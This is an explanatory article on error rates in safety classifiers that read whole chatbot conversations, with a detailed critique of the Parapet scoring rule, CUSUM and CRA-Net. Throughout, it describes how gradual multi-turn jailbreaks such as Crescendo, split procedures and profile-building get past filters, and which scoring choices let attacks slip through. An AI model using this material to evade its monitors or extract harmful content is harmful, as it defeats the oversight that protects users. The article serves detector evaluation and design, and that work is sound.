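# False positives and false negatives in safety classifiers that follow a conversation

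## The two errors and how they add up over a conversation

A conversational safety classifier is a program that reads what a person and an AI chatbot write to each other and labels it as harmful or not. Companies run these classifiers alongside their chatbots, for instance to stop a chatbot from helping with a weapon or a fraud, or to notice a user in danger. The classifier can flag something harmless, which is a false positive (a false alarm), or pass something harmful, which is a false negative (a miss). Some classifiers judge each message alone, while others read the conversation so far, because a person can spread a harmful request over messages that each look innocent. Reading the earlier messages affects both errors, and a long conversation gives the classifier many chances to make either one.

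### What goes in and what comes out

The classifier receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with its author, and estimates the probability that the conversation is harmful. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags any conversation that scores at or above it. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) defines the task this way, which is typical. Some classifiers score only the finished conversation. Others give a new score after every turn (one user message, with the model's reply where that matters), so that the operator can step in before the conversation ends.

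Many of these classifiers are language models that answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", so developers have to derive a numerical score indirectly. *TWGuard* (2026), for example, uses the probability that the model assigned to the first token (a word or piece of a word) of its verdict.

A classifier can judge a single message, an exchange or a whole conversation, and an operator can pool flags from many conversations to judge an account. An exchange is the model's output together with the input and the conversation that led to it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers work at this level and can block a reply while the model is still writing it. An error rate means little unless the level is stated, because a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of messages will wrongly flag a good deal more than 1% of long conversations.

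"Harmful" also needs a definition. Some datasets count a conversation as harmful if the user tried to get something forbidden, and others only if the model provided it. If the user tries and the model refuses, flagging the conversation is a true positive under the first definition and a false positive under the second.

### Harm spread over several turns

Gradual manipulation leads a model to harmful output over several turns, each of which may look harmless on its own. A well-known version is Crescendo, which Microsoft described in *How Microsoft discovers and mitigates evolving attacks against AI guardrails* (2024). The user asks for a little more each time, building on what the model has just written, and usually gets past the safeguards in fewer than ten turns.

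Microsoft's standard filters could not detect Crescendo at first because they checked only the current message for malicious intent, and no single message showed enough of it. Keywords did not help, and neither did the model's behaviour, since each request followed naturally from the model's last answer. Microsoft then passed the prior conversation to its existing detectors and reports, without giving a figure, that this alone made Crescendo significantly less effective.

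*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines a class of harmful conversations that a filter misses when it scores each turn alone. The filter flags any turn with a risk score of τ or more. A harmful conversation belongs to the class if every turn scores below τ but a second score, which also takes in the earlier turns, reaches its own threshold θ. Because the definition depends on the filter, a better one-message filter would shrink the class, though it would hardly empty it. In one of the paper's sketches, a user asks a series of narrow technical questions, each with an acceptable answer, and the answers together make up a forbidden procedure. In another, a user collects harmless facts about a person until they are enough to identify or target that person.

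A student or a journalist may ask much the same questions as an attacker, in a similar order. So the history that helps a classifier detect an attack also contains more innocent material that resembles one. The history can also hide harm. When a classifier scores one suspicious turn together with thirty harmless ones, the harmless turns may weaken the signal, an effect called dilution.

### Counting the errors

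*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) tested a scoring rule on 10,654 conversations. The results are a convenient example because they include the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 534 | 54 | 588 |
| Harmless conversations | 121 | 9,945 | 10,066 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 534 of 588, or 90.8%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 121 of 10,066, or 1.2%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 534 of 655, or 81.5%. The flag rate is the share of all items that the classifier flags, about 6.1%. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is 98.4%. It is the least useful of these figures, because a classifier that never flagged anything would score 94.5% on the same conversations.

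Almost all the harmless conversations in the table came from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations that researchers often use as a sample of ordinary traffic. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) collected them by offering free access to ChatGPT, without an account, to people who agreed to share their chats. The 2024 release held about a million conversations. *Search Arena* (2025) reports 4.8 million for a later version, 3.2 million of which remain after filtering for toxicity.

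WildChat has some known faults as a stand-in for ordinary traffic. *Trust No Bot* (2024) points out that WildChat's collection method may have attracted people with sensitive or disallowed requests. Zhao and colleagues ran two automatic toxicity detectors over the user turns. At least one detector flagged 10.5% of the turns, but both flagged only 3.7%, so most of the flagged turns were flagged by only one detector. Corll kept only conversations in which every turn was labelled non-toxic. That is a sensible way to get a harmless sample, but it probably also removes many innocent chats on touchy subjects, where a classifier is most likely to make mistakes. The conversations are also short, averaging 2.5 turns with only 3.7% running beyond ten, so a false positive rate measured on WildChat mostly describes short chats.

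### Moving the threshold

Suppose a classifier gives three harmful conversations the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If it flags every conversation that scores above 0.65, it misses one harmful conversation and wrongly flags none. If the threshold is 0.35, it misses none and wrongly flags one. No threshold avoids both errors, because one harmful conversation (0.4) scores below a harmless one (0.6).

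ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this ranking. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The seven conversations form twelve pairs of one harmful and one harmless conversation. The harmful one scores higher in eleven of these pairs, so the ROC-AUC is about 0.92. Moving the threshold doesn't change that figure, but a better classifier would raise it. For example, if a classifier gave the third harmful conversation 0.65 instead of 0.4, a threshold of 0.62 would produce no errors.

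Mishra and colleagues ran two published guard models (language models trained to label harmful content) on the same 972 conversations, a mix of human-written attacks and ordinary shared chats. Llama Guard 3 reached a ROC-AUC of 0.695 and Qwen3Guard reached 0.997. With Llama Guard 3, an operator has to choose between few misses and few false alarms. Qwen3Guard allows both, at least on a test like this one, where the harmless chats were not written to resemble attacks.

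A low rate of one error means little without the rate of the other, since a classifier that flags very little will raise few false alarms even if it misses many harmful items. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as content moderators, found that general-purpose models had a mean false-alarm rate of 32.9% and that all four dedicated guards had lower rates. But two of those guards, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of the harmful items.

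People too often set the threshold by habit, commonly at the default of 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that two guard models had their best F1, a score that combines precision and recall, at a threshold of around 0.1. Some classifiers leave little room to adjust the threshold. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict gave scores of almost exactly 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases. When the researchers limited its false positive rate to 1%, it kept about a tenth of its recall.

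### What each error costs

Decision theory has a simple rule for the threshold, provided that someone can put a price on both errors. Let p be the probability that a conversation is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and count correct decisions as free. Flagging the conversation has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the flag is wrong with probability 1 − p. Passing it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

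p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive the cut-off for flagging from how much worse one error is than the other. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag any conversation with more than a 1/1,001 (about 0.1%) chance of being harmful, even one that is 99.8% likely to be innocent. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a similar example, in which a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

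The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about one in a thousand of the conversations that score 0.1% must be harmful. Good ranking does not guarantee this, and neither does good calibration on a test set, because the probabilities depend on how common harm is where the classifier is used. Elkan proved a formula for correcting them when that share changes, assuming that the harmful and the harmless conversations each stay the same in kind. For example, if a classifier is calibrated on a test set that is half harmful, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of harm. In traffic where one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, those odds shrink by a factor of 9,999, so the same score means a probability of about 0.09%, just below the 0.1% cut-off. An operator who set the threshold at a raw score of 0.001 would flag nearly everything.

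Estimating how much harm each error does is the harder problem. Ling and Sheng remark that work on the subject usually assumes the costs of errors are given, but for a chatbot they seldom are. The damage from a miss happens outside the chat, if it happens at all, and the user might have found the same help elsewhere. Misses also differ in severity, so a missed minor insult should not count the same as a missed conversation about a weapon. False alarms are easier to notice, but their harm is also hard to measure. *TWGuard* reports from deployment that they can substantially degrade the user's experience and add to maintenance costs, but it quantifies neither effect. The harm also depends on what the flag does, since a blocked answer harms an innocent user more than a silent entry in a review queue.

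Misses are hard to count because nobody normally reviews the conversations a classifier passed. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations about mental health, had clinicians read 600 conversations drawn at random, without knowing what the classifier had decided. If the reviewers find no misses in a sample of 600, the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the sample size) puts the rate of missed cases below 0.5% of all conversations, or one in 200, with 95% confidence. A review of that size could easily miss a harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

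Designers therefore choose thresholds by other means, which imply a trade-off between misses and false alarms without stating it. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two thresholds. The first maximises the Youden index, which is recall minus the false positive rate. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, weighting the two rates equally treats one miss as being as bad as 9,999 false alarms. The second is set at the lowest score of any known harmful item, so that the classifier misses none of them. This does not guarantee that it will catch harmful items nobody has collected yet, and one unusual example with a very low score can lower the threshold so far that the classifier flags ordinary conversations.

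### When harm is rare

Recall and the false positive rate each describe one class of conversation, so they do not change when harm becomes rarer. Precision does. Write π for the share of conversations that are harmful, the base rate. Then, as in Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*,

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate).

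If one in 10,000 conversations is harmful, a million conversations include 100 harmful ones. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 90 of them but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless conversations. Of its 10,089 flags, 90 are correct, so its precision is 0.9%.

Better recall would barely improve precision. If the classifier caught all 100 harmful conversations, precision would rise to 1.0%. Halving the false positive rate would nearly double it, to 1.8%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) similarly argues that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that watches computer networks for break-ins.

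Published precision figures mostly come from test sets with far more harm than real traffic. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial moderation service, warns that a balanced set overstates the precision a moderator will see, and adds estimates for harm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026), a detector for multi-turn attacks had a ROC-AUC of 94.0% and a precision of 93.5% on a balanced set. It caught 78.6% of harmful conversations and raised false alarms on 5.5% of harmless ones. At one harmful conversation in 10,000, those rates would give a precision of about 0.14%, and Corll's precision would fall from 81.5% to about 0.75%.

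Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect on detectors that read the logs of AI agents (models that act through tools such as mail or banking software) rather than chats. When 2% of sessions were attacked, a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Changing only the share of harmless sessions built to look suspicious varied that precision from 3.9% to 11.7%.

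A classifier with low precision can still be worth using, depending on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the example of a million conversations, the classifier prevents 90 misses and raises 9,999 false alarms, or about 111 for each miss prevented. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the classifier is well worth using, even though 99% of its flags are wrong. If a miss is only 50 times as bad, the operator would do better without the classifier.

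The flag rate is a poor measure of how much harm there is. The same classifier flags about 1% of traffic when 0.01% is harmful, which overstates the harm by a factor of a hundred. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows, for automated labelling on a content platform, that when violations are rare the false positive rate distorts the count far more than recall does. Expert reviewers there found that false positives were rarely plainly innocent and mostly lay close to the policy line. Wrong flags tend to affect people who are near that line for legitimate reasons, and they may well return to the same subject in the next turn.

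### Fifty turns instead of one

Suppose a classifier checks every turn and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If the errors are independent, a harmless 50-turn conversation has a probability of 0.999^50, or about 95.1%, of raising no false alarm, so about 4.9% of such conversations contain at least one. For ten-turn conversations, the figure is 1.0%. To limit false alarms to 0.1% of harmless 50-turn conversations, the operator would need a false positive rate of about 0.002% per turn.

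In practice, errors within a conversation are correlated. Whatever misled the classifier at turn 12, perhaps a crime novel in progress or a nurse's question about overdoses, is usually still there at turn 13, and a classifier that reads the history reads it again. If all the false alarms fall on 1% of harmless conversations, and each turn in those conversations has a 10% chance of a wrong flag, the average over all turns is still 0.1%. Over 50 turns, only about 1% of harmless conversations have a false alarm, compared with 4.9% if errors were independent, but the affected conversations average about five each.

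*TAF-MED* (2026) reports data on such clustering, though for unsafe chatbot answers rather than classifier errors. Across 4,000 three-turn conversations about self-treatment, the models gave unsafe answers 26.4% of the time at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third. If these had been independent, about 87% of conversations would have contained at least one unsafe answer, but the actual share was 71.6%. When errors cluster like this, the rate for the whole conversation lies between the highest rate at any one turn and the rate expected if errors were independent. To find out where, an operator has to measure false positives on whole conversations, including long ones.

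Repeated checks also give the classifier more chances to catch an attack. If it catches a harmful turn 30% of the time and its misses are independent, it has an 83% chance of catching at least one of five harmful turns. Flagging a conversation as soon as any turn looks bad therefore works much like lowering the threshold, with fewer misses and more false alarms. AlignmentCheck, an agent monitor that Abbasi and colleagues tested, flags a whole session if it flags any step. The version that ran on an openly available model was good at ranking attacked sessions above benign ones, with a ROC-AUC of 0.930, but at a 2% attack rate more than 90% of its flags would be false.

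Misses also cluster, and gradual manipulation is the worst case. If no single turn looks harmful, a filter that reads each turn separately will miss the fifth for the same reason it missed the first. A classifier that reads the whole conversation so far is more likely to catch the manipulation, because each turn adds evidence. *PsychoPass* (2026) tested a guard model, Llama Guard 4, on different lengths of the same adversarial conversations. It caught 9% of them from the first four turns and 24% from the first six, but by then the model may already have given the harmful answer.

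### Three kinds of persistence

People who write about these systems use "persistent" for three different things: a signal, a flag and a user.

A persistent signal, meaning suspicion that recurs over several turns or tokens, is evidence of harm because one odd phrase may be an accident, but the same kind of phrase in every turn is less likely to be. How much less likely depends on the clustering just described, since a harmless conversation can also raise suspicion repeatedly, as when a user is writing a novel whose villain makes threats in every chapter. A classifier that counts each recurrence as independent evidence will overestimate the danger.

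A persistent flag is one whose effect lasts beyond the message that caused it. Here the effect lasts because of how the operator responds, which makes a false positive more harmful. In Claude Fable 5, for example, a flag changes which model answers. In the earlier example of 50-turn conversations, independent false alarms occur on 0.1% of turns. If each flag affects one turn, 0.1% of harmless turns are affected. If a flag lasts until the end of the conversation, about 2.5% are, even though the classifier makes the same number of mistakes. By the cost rule, the threshold should then go up. If a miss does as much harm as 1,000 single-turn false alarms and a wrong flag spoils 25 turns, the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 2.4%. The argument for a lasting flag is that an attacker who has just set one off may well try again.

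Some attackers keep trying after a refusal. Corll cites research in which the chance of a successful attack rises with each attempt, quickly at first and then more slowly towards a ceiling, so a miss rate measured on single attempts understates how often a persistent attacker can succeed. Innocent users also often rephrase a reasonable question and ask again after a refusal. If a classifier treats repetition as suspicious, its first false positive may make a second more likely.

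## Peak + Accumulation, a rule that counts suspicious turns

Many companies put a proxy, a program that passes on or blocks each request, between their application and the language model. Each request includes the earlier messages, so the proxy has the history it needs to detect an attack spread over several turns. But it usually can't use a second language model to judge the conversation. By Corll's estimate, that would add 100 to 500 milliseconds to each request. It would also cost money, and an attacker can manipulate the second model as well as the first. Proxies therefore rely on fixed rules, such as a search for known phrases.

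In March 2026 Corll published Peak + Accumulation, a formula that turns the results of such a search into one score for the whole conversation, and built it into an open-source proxy called Parapet. The formula is short enough that a reader can work out by hand which harmless chats it will block and which attacks it will miss.

The search looks for four categories of phrase in each user message and each message from a tool. The categories are instructions to take on an unrestricted role (weight 0.5), instructions planted for later (0.4), claims that somebody in authority has given permission (0.3), and questions that probe whether the model would break a rule (0.3). A turn's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, up to a maximum of 1. Parapet blocks the request if the conversation scores 0.7 or more, which is higher than the weight of any single category.

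### Why an average does not work

The obvious way to combine the turns is to average them, perhaps with more weight on the recent ones. The version that Corll examines numbers the turns from 0 to n − 1 and gives turn i the weight

w_i = 1 + i / (n − 1),

so the last turn counts twice as much as the first. The conversation's score is the sum of s_i × w_i divided by the sum of the w_i, where s_i is the score of turn i. Now suppose that every turn has the same score s. Then s comes out of the upper sum as a common factor, the two sums of weights cancel, and the result is s. Four turns that each score 0.5 average 0.5, the same as one such turn, and so do twenty.

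No set of weights avoids this, because an average can't exceed its highest value. If no turn reaches 0.7, the conversation can't either. Corll tried the average on nine handwritten attacks, and five scored between 0.3 and 0.5 although every user turn in them contained a suspicious phrase.

The proof is sound, but the paper slightly overstates the result when it says that a conversation full of matches scores the same as one suspicious turn in an otherwise clean conversation. A four-turn chat with a single 0.5 in its last turn has a weighted average of 0.17, against 0.50 if all four turns match. The average therefore rises as more turns match, and an operator could separate these two chats by lowering the threshold to 0.4. But at that threshold, a chat with one turn at the maximum score of 1 and three clean turns would still pass, because the clean turns dilute the average to at most 0.33.

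### The formula

Peak + Accumulation starts from the highest-scoring turn and adds to it:

score = peak + 0.45 × match ratio + 0.15 × (categories − 1) + escalation bonus + repetition bonus.

The peak is the highest score of any turn. The match ratio is the share of turns that match anything. The third term counts the different categories that appear in the conversation and is zero if there are none. The escalation bonus is 0.2 and applies when the scores rise strictly over the last three or more turns. The repetition bonus is 0.7 and applies when the user repeatedly sends nearly the same message. Parapet caps the total at 1.

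Corll works through three conversations of four turns:

- The turns score 0, 0, 0 and 0.3. The peak is 0.3 and a quarter of the turns match, so the total is 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.4125, and Parapet lets the request through.
- The turns score 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.5, from two different categories. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.875, and Parapet blocks it.
- All four turns score 0.5 in the same category. The total is 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, and Parapet blocks this one too, although its average is only 0.5.

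The repetition bonus has the largest effect of any term. To compare two messages, Parapet lists every sequence of three consecutive words in each and divides the number of sequences they share by the number of different sequences in the two together. If someone changes one word in the middle of a 30-word message, the two versions share 25 of their 31 different sequences, a similarity of 0.81. The bonus applies when three consecutive pairs of neighbouring messages each exceed 0.5, which takes four similar messages. Parapet ignores messages of fewer than 20 tokens.

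Corll bases this term on a finding by Yang and co-authors that multi-turn attacks succeed in much the same way as repeated attempts at a single-turn attack. If so, a filter that judges each attempt separately gives a persistent user a new chance every time, even when no attempt looks worse than the last.

The bonus equals the blocking threshold, though the paper describes it as "near-threshold alone". Parapet blocks at 0.7 or above, so by the published definition four similar messages are enough to trigger a block, even if none contains a suspicious phrase. Someone who pastes in the same product description four times, with slightly different instructions each time, would be blocked. An attacker who rewrites each attempt from scratch would avoid this block, because the new wording shares few three-word sequences with the old.

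### The share of suspicious turns, not their number

Suppose a chat contains one phrase from the 0.5 category and nothing else suspicious. If the chat has two turns, it scores 0.5 + 0.45/2 = 0.725, and Parapet blocks it. If it has three turns, it scores 0.65 and passes. Similarly, a chat with four such phrases is blocked if it has eight turns (0.725) but passes if it has ten (0.68).

The formula accounts for persistence by adding a share, which is an average, so much of the problem it was meant to solve comes back. If every turn scores 0.5 in one category, the total is 0.95 after two turns and still 0.95 after two hundred. The third example now ends in a block because the extra 0.45 lifts the ceiling above the threshold, but more evidence of the same kind doesn't raise the score any further.

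If a conversation has phrases from only one category, Parapet blocks it only if the share of matching turns reaches 44% for the category that weighs 0.5, 67% for the one that weighs 0.4, or 89% for the two that weigh 0.3. After a harmless opening, an unbroken run of matches from the 0.5 category therefore has to last about four-fifths as long as the opening. That means four matches in a row after five harmless turns, or forty after fifty.

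Short chats have the opposite problem. By default, the multi-turn layer stays off until the conversation contains two user messages. If the first message contains a role-play phrase and the second is an ordinary question, the first passes because the layer is off, but the second request scores 0.725 and Parapet blocks it. If the application keeps that question in the history and the user sends another ordinary one, the score drops to 0.65 and Parapet lets the chat continue. Raising the minimum to three messages would remove this kind of false positive but leave two-turn attacks to other filters.

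A message that matches two categories at once scores at least 0.6, and the second category adds 0.15. Neither number can fall as the conversation grows, so Parapet will block every later request that still includes the message in its history, however harmless the rest is. Whether a false positive blocks one message or the whole conversation therefore depends on whether the flagged sentence matched one category or two, which has little to do with how dangerous the user is.

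### CUSUM, which does accumulate

Corll names CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, as one of the models for the formula. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 as a way to notice that an industrial process has drifted. Applied to the scores of a conversation, it keeps a running total

g_t = max(0, g_(t−1) + s_t − k)

and raises an alarm when g_t reaches a level h. Each turn adds its score and subtracts a fixed allowance k. Suspicious turns push the total up and clean ones bring it down, but never below zero, so a long harmless opening earns no credit against what comes later.

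The table below applies all three rules to the same scores, with illustrative values of k = 0.25 and h = 0.75 for CUSUM. All the 0.5 scores belong to one category, and the 0.3 scores to another.

| Scores, turn by turn | Weighted average | Peak + Accumulation | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.41, passes | 0.05, no alarm |
| 0, 0.3, 0, 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.875, blocked | 0.25, no alarm |
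| 0.5 four times | 0.50 | 0.95, blocked | alarm at turn 3 |
| 0, 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.725, blocked | 0.25, no alarm |
| 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.65, passes | 0.25, no alarm |
| four clean turns, then 0.5 four times | 0.30 | 0.725, blocked | alarm at turn 7 |
| six clean turns, then 0.5 four times | 0.24 | 0.68, passes | alarm at turn 9 |

CUSUM gives the same answer in the last two rows, as it should, because the suspicious part of the two conversations is identical. It also doesn't flag the two-turn chat. But it doesn't account for the mixture of categories in the second row, and with this allowance, a conversation that scored 0.3 on every turn would need fifteen turns to set off the alarm. Peak + Accumulation blocks that conversation from the second turn, with a score of 0.75. A smaller allowance k would let CUSUM catch it sooner, but the total would also take longer to fall after an innocent remark.

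Page judged such schemes by their average run length, the average number of observations before an alarm. This should be long when nothing is wrong, because any alarm is then false, and short when something is wrong, because it then measures the delay in detection. Raising h makes false alarms rarer but delays detection.

Suppose one harmless turn in twenty matches the 0.5 category, independently of the others. With h = 0.75, an attack that matches on every turn sets off the alarm at its third turn, and a harmless conversation would run for about 8,000 turns on average before a false alarm. With h = 0.5, the attack sets off the alarm at its second turn, but the average time to a false alarm drops to 420 turns, making false alarms about nineteen times as frequent.

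Harmless matches cluster in real chats. If a novelist's villain triggers a match on every turn, CUSUM raises an alarm on the third turn, as it would for an attacker. No rule for adding up the scores can distinguish the novelist from the attacker if their turns get the same scores.

### What the test found

In Corll's test, the formula caught 90.8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 121 of the harmless conversations (1.20%). All 121 came from the test's 10,000 WildChat conversations. The flagged conversations included role-play, discussions of what AI systems can do, and fiction with authority figures.

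The paper attributes these errors to imprecise search patterns, but the scoring also contributed. The WildChat sample contains only conversations with at least three user turns, where a single match in one category can't bring the score to 0.7. Each of the 121 conversations must therefore have matched in several turns, matched in more than one category, or contained near-identical long messages. The patterns wrongly matched fiction, and the formula then counted each further line of it as more evidence.

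Better patterns would help, but searching for surface features has limits. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Corll (2026) tested other layers of Parapet that judge one message at a time, using 248 attacks and 276 harmless texts. The 75 handwritten patterns found only 14.1% of the attacks. The paper reports their precision as 99.2%, which can't be right for this test set. The patterns found 35 attacks, so their precision would be 100% with no false alarms and at most 97.2% with one or more.

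A small classifier that learned from sequences of letters did much better, finding 96.0% of the attacks with false alarms on 31 of the 276 harmless texts. But when Corll ran it on 2,386 documents about computer security, many of which quote attacks to discuss them, it flagged 51.9%. A security student who asks about such a document will probably quote from it more than once, and a persistence term would add to the suspicion each time.

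The 1.20% also leaves out two sources of false alarms. Corll switched off Parapet's single-message patterns for the test because their false alarms were being counted against the multi-turn layer. This was the right way to test the formula, but a user of the full system is exposed to false alarms from every layer. The test also appears to score each conversation once, at its full length, whereas the proxy scores it again at every request. A chat that passes at its tenth turn might have been blocked at its second. The average WildChat conversation has only 2.5 turns, so the two-turn chats in which a single phrase is enough to trigger a block must be common, and the sample excluded them.

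Another 60 harmless conversations each contained one suspicious turn among three or four clean ones. Parapet blocked none of them, which Corll takes as confirmation that isolated phrases don't cause false positives. But this result follows from the scoring arithmetic, because a single match in a conversation of that length scores at most 0.65 unless it falls into two categories.

### Attacks made from the detector's own categories

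There was no public collection of multi-turn attacks of this type, so Corll assembled one with 588 attacks. Nine were handwritten. The other 579 came from WildJailbreak, a large public set of artificial attack prompts. Corll extracted 5,529 sentences that fit the four categories of Parapet's search and combined them into conversations. The detector was therefore looking for the same kinds of phrase that Corll had used to select the sentences. This is a fair way to check how well the formula adds up matches, but it reveals little about how often a real attacker would use such phrases.

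The overall recall of 90.8% also depends on the mix of attacks in the test. Of the 579 assembled attacks, Parapet caught all 300 that combined several categories, about 78% of the 179 that stuck to one category, and 85% of the 100 that opened with harmless turns and then escalated. The same formula would have had lower recall on a test with a smaller share of multi-category attacks.

The 15 missed attacks in the escalating group can't have triggered the formula's bonus for escalation. Scores that rise strictly over three turns require at least two categories and a peak of 0.4, so the bonus would bring the total above 0.7 in a conversation of any length. The scores in these attacks presumably rose once and then stayed level, while the harmless opening lowered the match ratio.

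The same recipe explains what Corll calls a phase transition. The factor of 0.45 on the match ratio is adjustable, and the paper reports results for values from 0.15 to 0.65. When the factor rises from 0.375 to 0.400, recall jumps from 77.4% to 89.8%, or by about 73 attacks, while the rule flags only about eight more harmless chats. Two of the categories have a weight of 0.3. If every turn of an attack matches one of these, its score is 0.3 plus the factor, which is 0.675 at the lower setting and exactly 0.700, the threshold, at the higher one. As Corll explains, all such attacks cross the threshold together. The jump is steep because the test contained many of them. If only three in four turns match, an attack reaches the threshold when the factor is about 0.53, so a more varied set of attacks would have spread the gain over a range of settings.

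Corll chose a factor of 0.45, explaining that it leaves a margin above the jump and still lets through a chat in which three turns out of four match a category of weight 0.3. The paper also says F1 is highest at this setting, but its own figures give a higher F1 at 0.6. Recall there is 95.9% and the false positive rate is 1.51%, which works out to an F1 of 86.5%, compared with 85.9% at 0.45.

The higher setting would have caught 30 more attacks and blocked 31 more harmless chats. Corll stayed at 0.45 and accepted the extra misses, a choice that is easier to defend in real traffic than in the test, which had one attack for every 17 harmless conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, moving from 0.45 to 0.6 would block about 600 more harmless chats for each additional attack caught. But at that rate of attacks, the formula's precision is below 1% at either setting, so the paper's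 81.5% precision doesn't support Corll's remark that the patterns are specific enough for production.

It is also doubtful that the test was independent of the tuning. According to the paper, Corll chose the settings on one part of the data and measured the final results once, on a separate 20%. But the datasets it lists contain 9, 579, 6, 60 and 10,000 conversations, which add up to 10,654, the size of the reported test set. If this were 20% of the data, the full collection would contain about 53,000 conversations, and the paper describes no such collection. The chart of the different settings should come from the tuning data, but its stated size is 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations, which is also 10,654 in total, and its figures at 0.45 are the same as the final results.

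Corll most likely tuned and tested the formula on the same conversations. With so few settings to adjust, this may not have made the false positive rate look much better than it is. The recall is more likely to be inflated, because one setting determined whether 73 attacks were caught. Parapet's *Open-source LLM security*, the project's home page, advertises the 90.8% recall and 1.20% false positive rate without any of these qualifications.

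Corll also ran the formula on two existing sets of conversations: SafeMTData, which contains gradual attacks in the style of Crescendo, and a set published by Anthropic, which contains attempts at social engineering. Neither the formula nor the weighted average caught any of these attacks. The attackers use ordinary language, so the phrase search finds no matches and every turn scores zero. Corll left both sets out of the headline results, saying that they test a different ability and that noticing where a topic is heading takes a language model.

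## CRA-Net and Zscaler's detector, trained on whole conversations

Two detectors published in 2026 learn from labelled conversations, whereas Parapet searches for set phrases. Mishra and colleagues took a few measurements at every turn and trained a small network, CRA-Net, on them. Zscaler, a security vendor, trained a larger network on the text itself. Both detectors can catch attacks that a one-message filter would miss, but their false positive rates depend heavily on which harmless conversations the researchers chose for the test.

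### Harm that no single turn shows

CRA stands for Conversational Risk Accumulation, the name that Mishra and colleagues give to the harmful conversations that a one-message filter misses. If g is that filter's score, with threshold τ, and G is the score that also takes in the earlier turns, with threshold θ, the condition is

max g(t_i) < τ and max G(t_i | t_1, …, t_(i−1)) ≥ θ.

The definition requires only that some such G exists, and it doesn't limit how many harmless conversations G may flag. A function that gave every conversation a score of 1 would therefore qualify, so the second condition excludes nothing. False positives can be measured only when somebody builds a particular G and tests it.

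### Three signals, and the harmless chats that raise them

The CRA framework computes three signals after every turn: drift, accumulation and the decline in refusals.

Drift measures how far the conversation has moved from its opening topic. An embedding model converts text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system converts the user's stated purpose at the start (e_0) and a summary of the conversation at turn t (e_t), and calculates

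drift = 1 − cos(e_0, e_t).

The result is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction, 1 if they are unrelated, and at most 2. A user with no bad intentions will have high drift if they plan a holiday, then ask for help with a cover letter and then a leaking dishwasher.

The accumulation signal tracks what the model has revealed about each person, organisation or place. For a person, the six tracked items are name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact details. Each item has a weight, from 0.05 for public facts to 0.35 for restricted ones. The signal is the revealed items' share of the total weight, multiplied by the square of the share of items revealed. The square is there because a nearly complete profile is much more dangerous than a few scattered facts. With equal weights, revealing three of the six items gives 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125, and revealing five gives 0.58. The signal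 can also rise in a harmless conversation, since a pupil who asks about the life of Marie Curie will soon collect most of the six items.

The refusal signal rises as the model refuses less often. The system searches each reply for typical refusal phrases, fits a straight line to the refusals over a window of about six turns, and reverses the sign of the slope. If a nurse asks about dangerous doses of a drug, is refused twice, and gets answers after explaining that she treats overdoses, the signal rises just as it would for an attacker whose repeated attempts had overcome the model's refusals.

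The keyword search is also crude. On 200 excerpts, its labels matched Llama Guard 3's only 11.5% of the time, no better than chance. Llama Guard 3 labels unsafe content rather than a drop in refusals, so the mismatch doesn't prove the keywords wrong, but the paper offers no better evidence that the keywords work.

### From a weighted sum to CRA-Net

The simplest way to combine the signals is to scale each to between 0 and 1 and add them with weights of 0.35 for drift, 0.45 for accumulation and 0.20 for refusals. To test this, Mishra and colleagues built CRA-Bench, a set of 1,200 artificial conversations of eight user turns each. Half are harmful, and half are harmless conversations on matching topics. The harmful half contains three kinds of attack: splitting a forbidden procedure into small questions, gradually wearing down the model's refusals, and collecting facts about a person.

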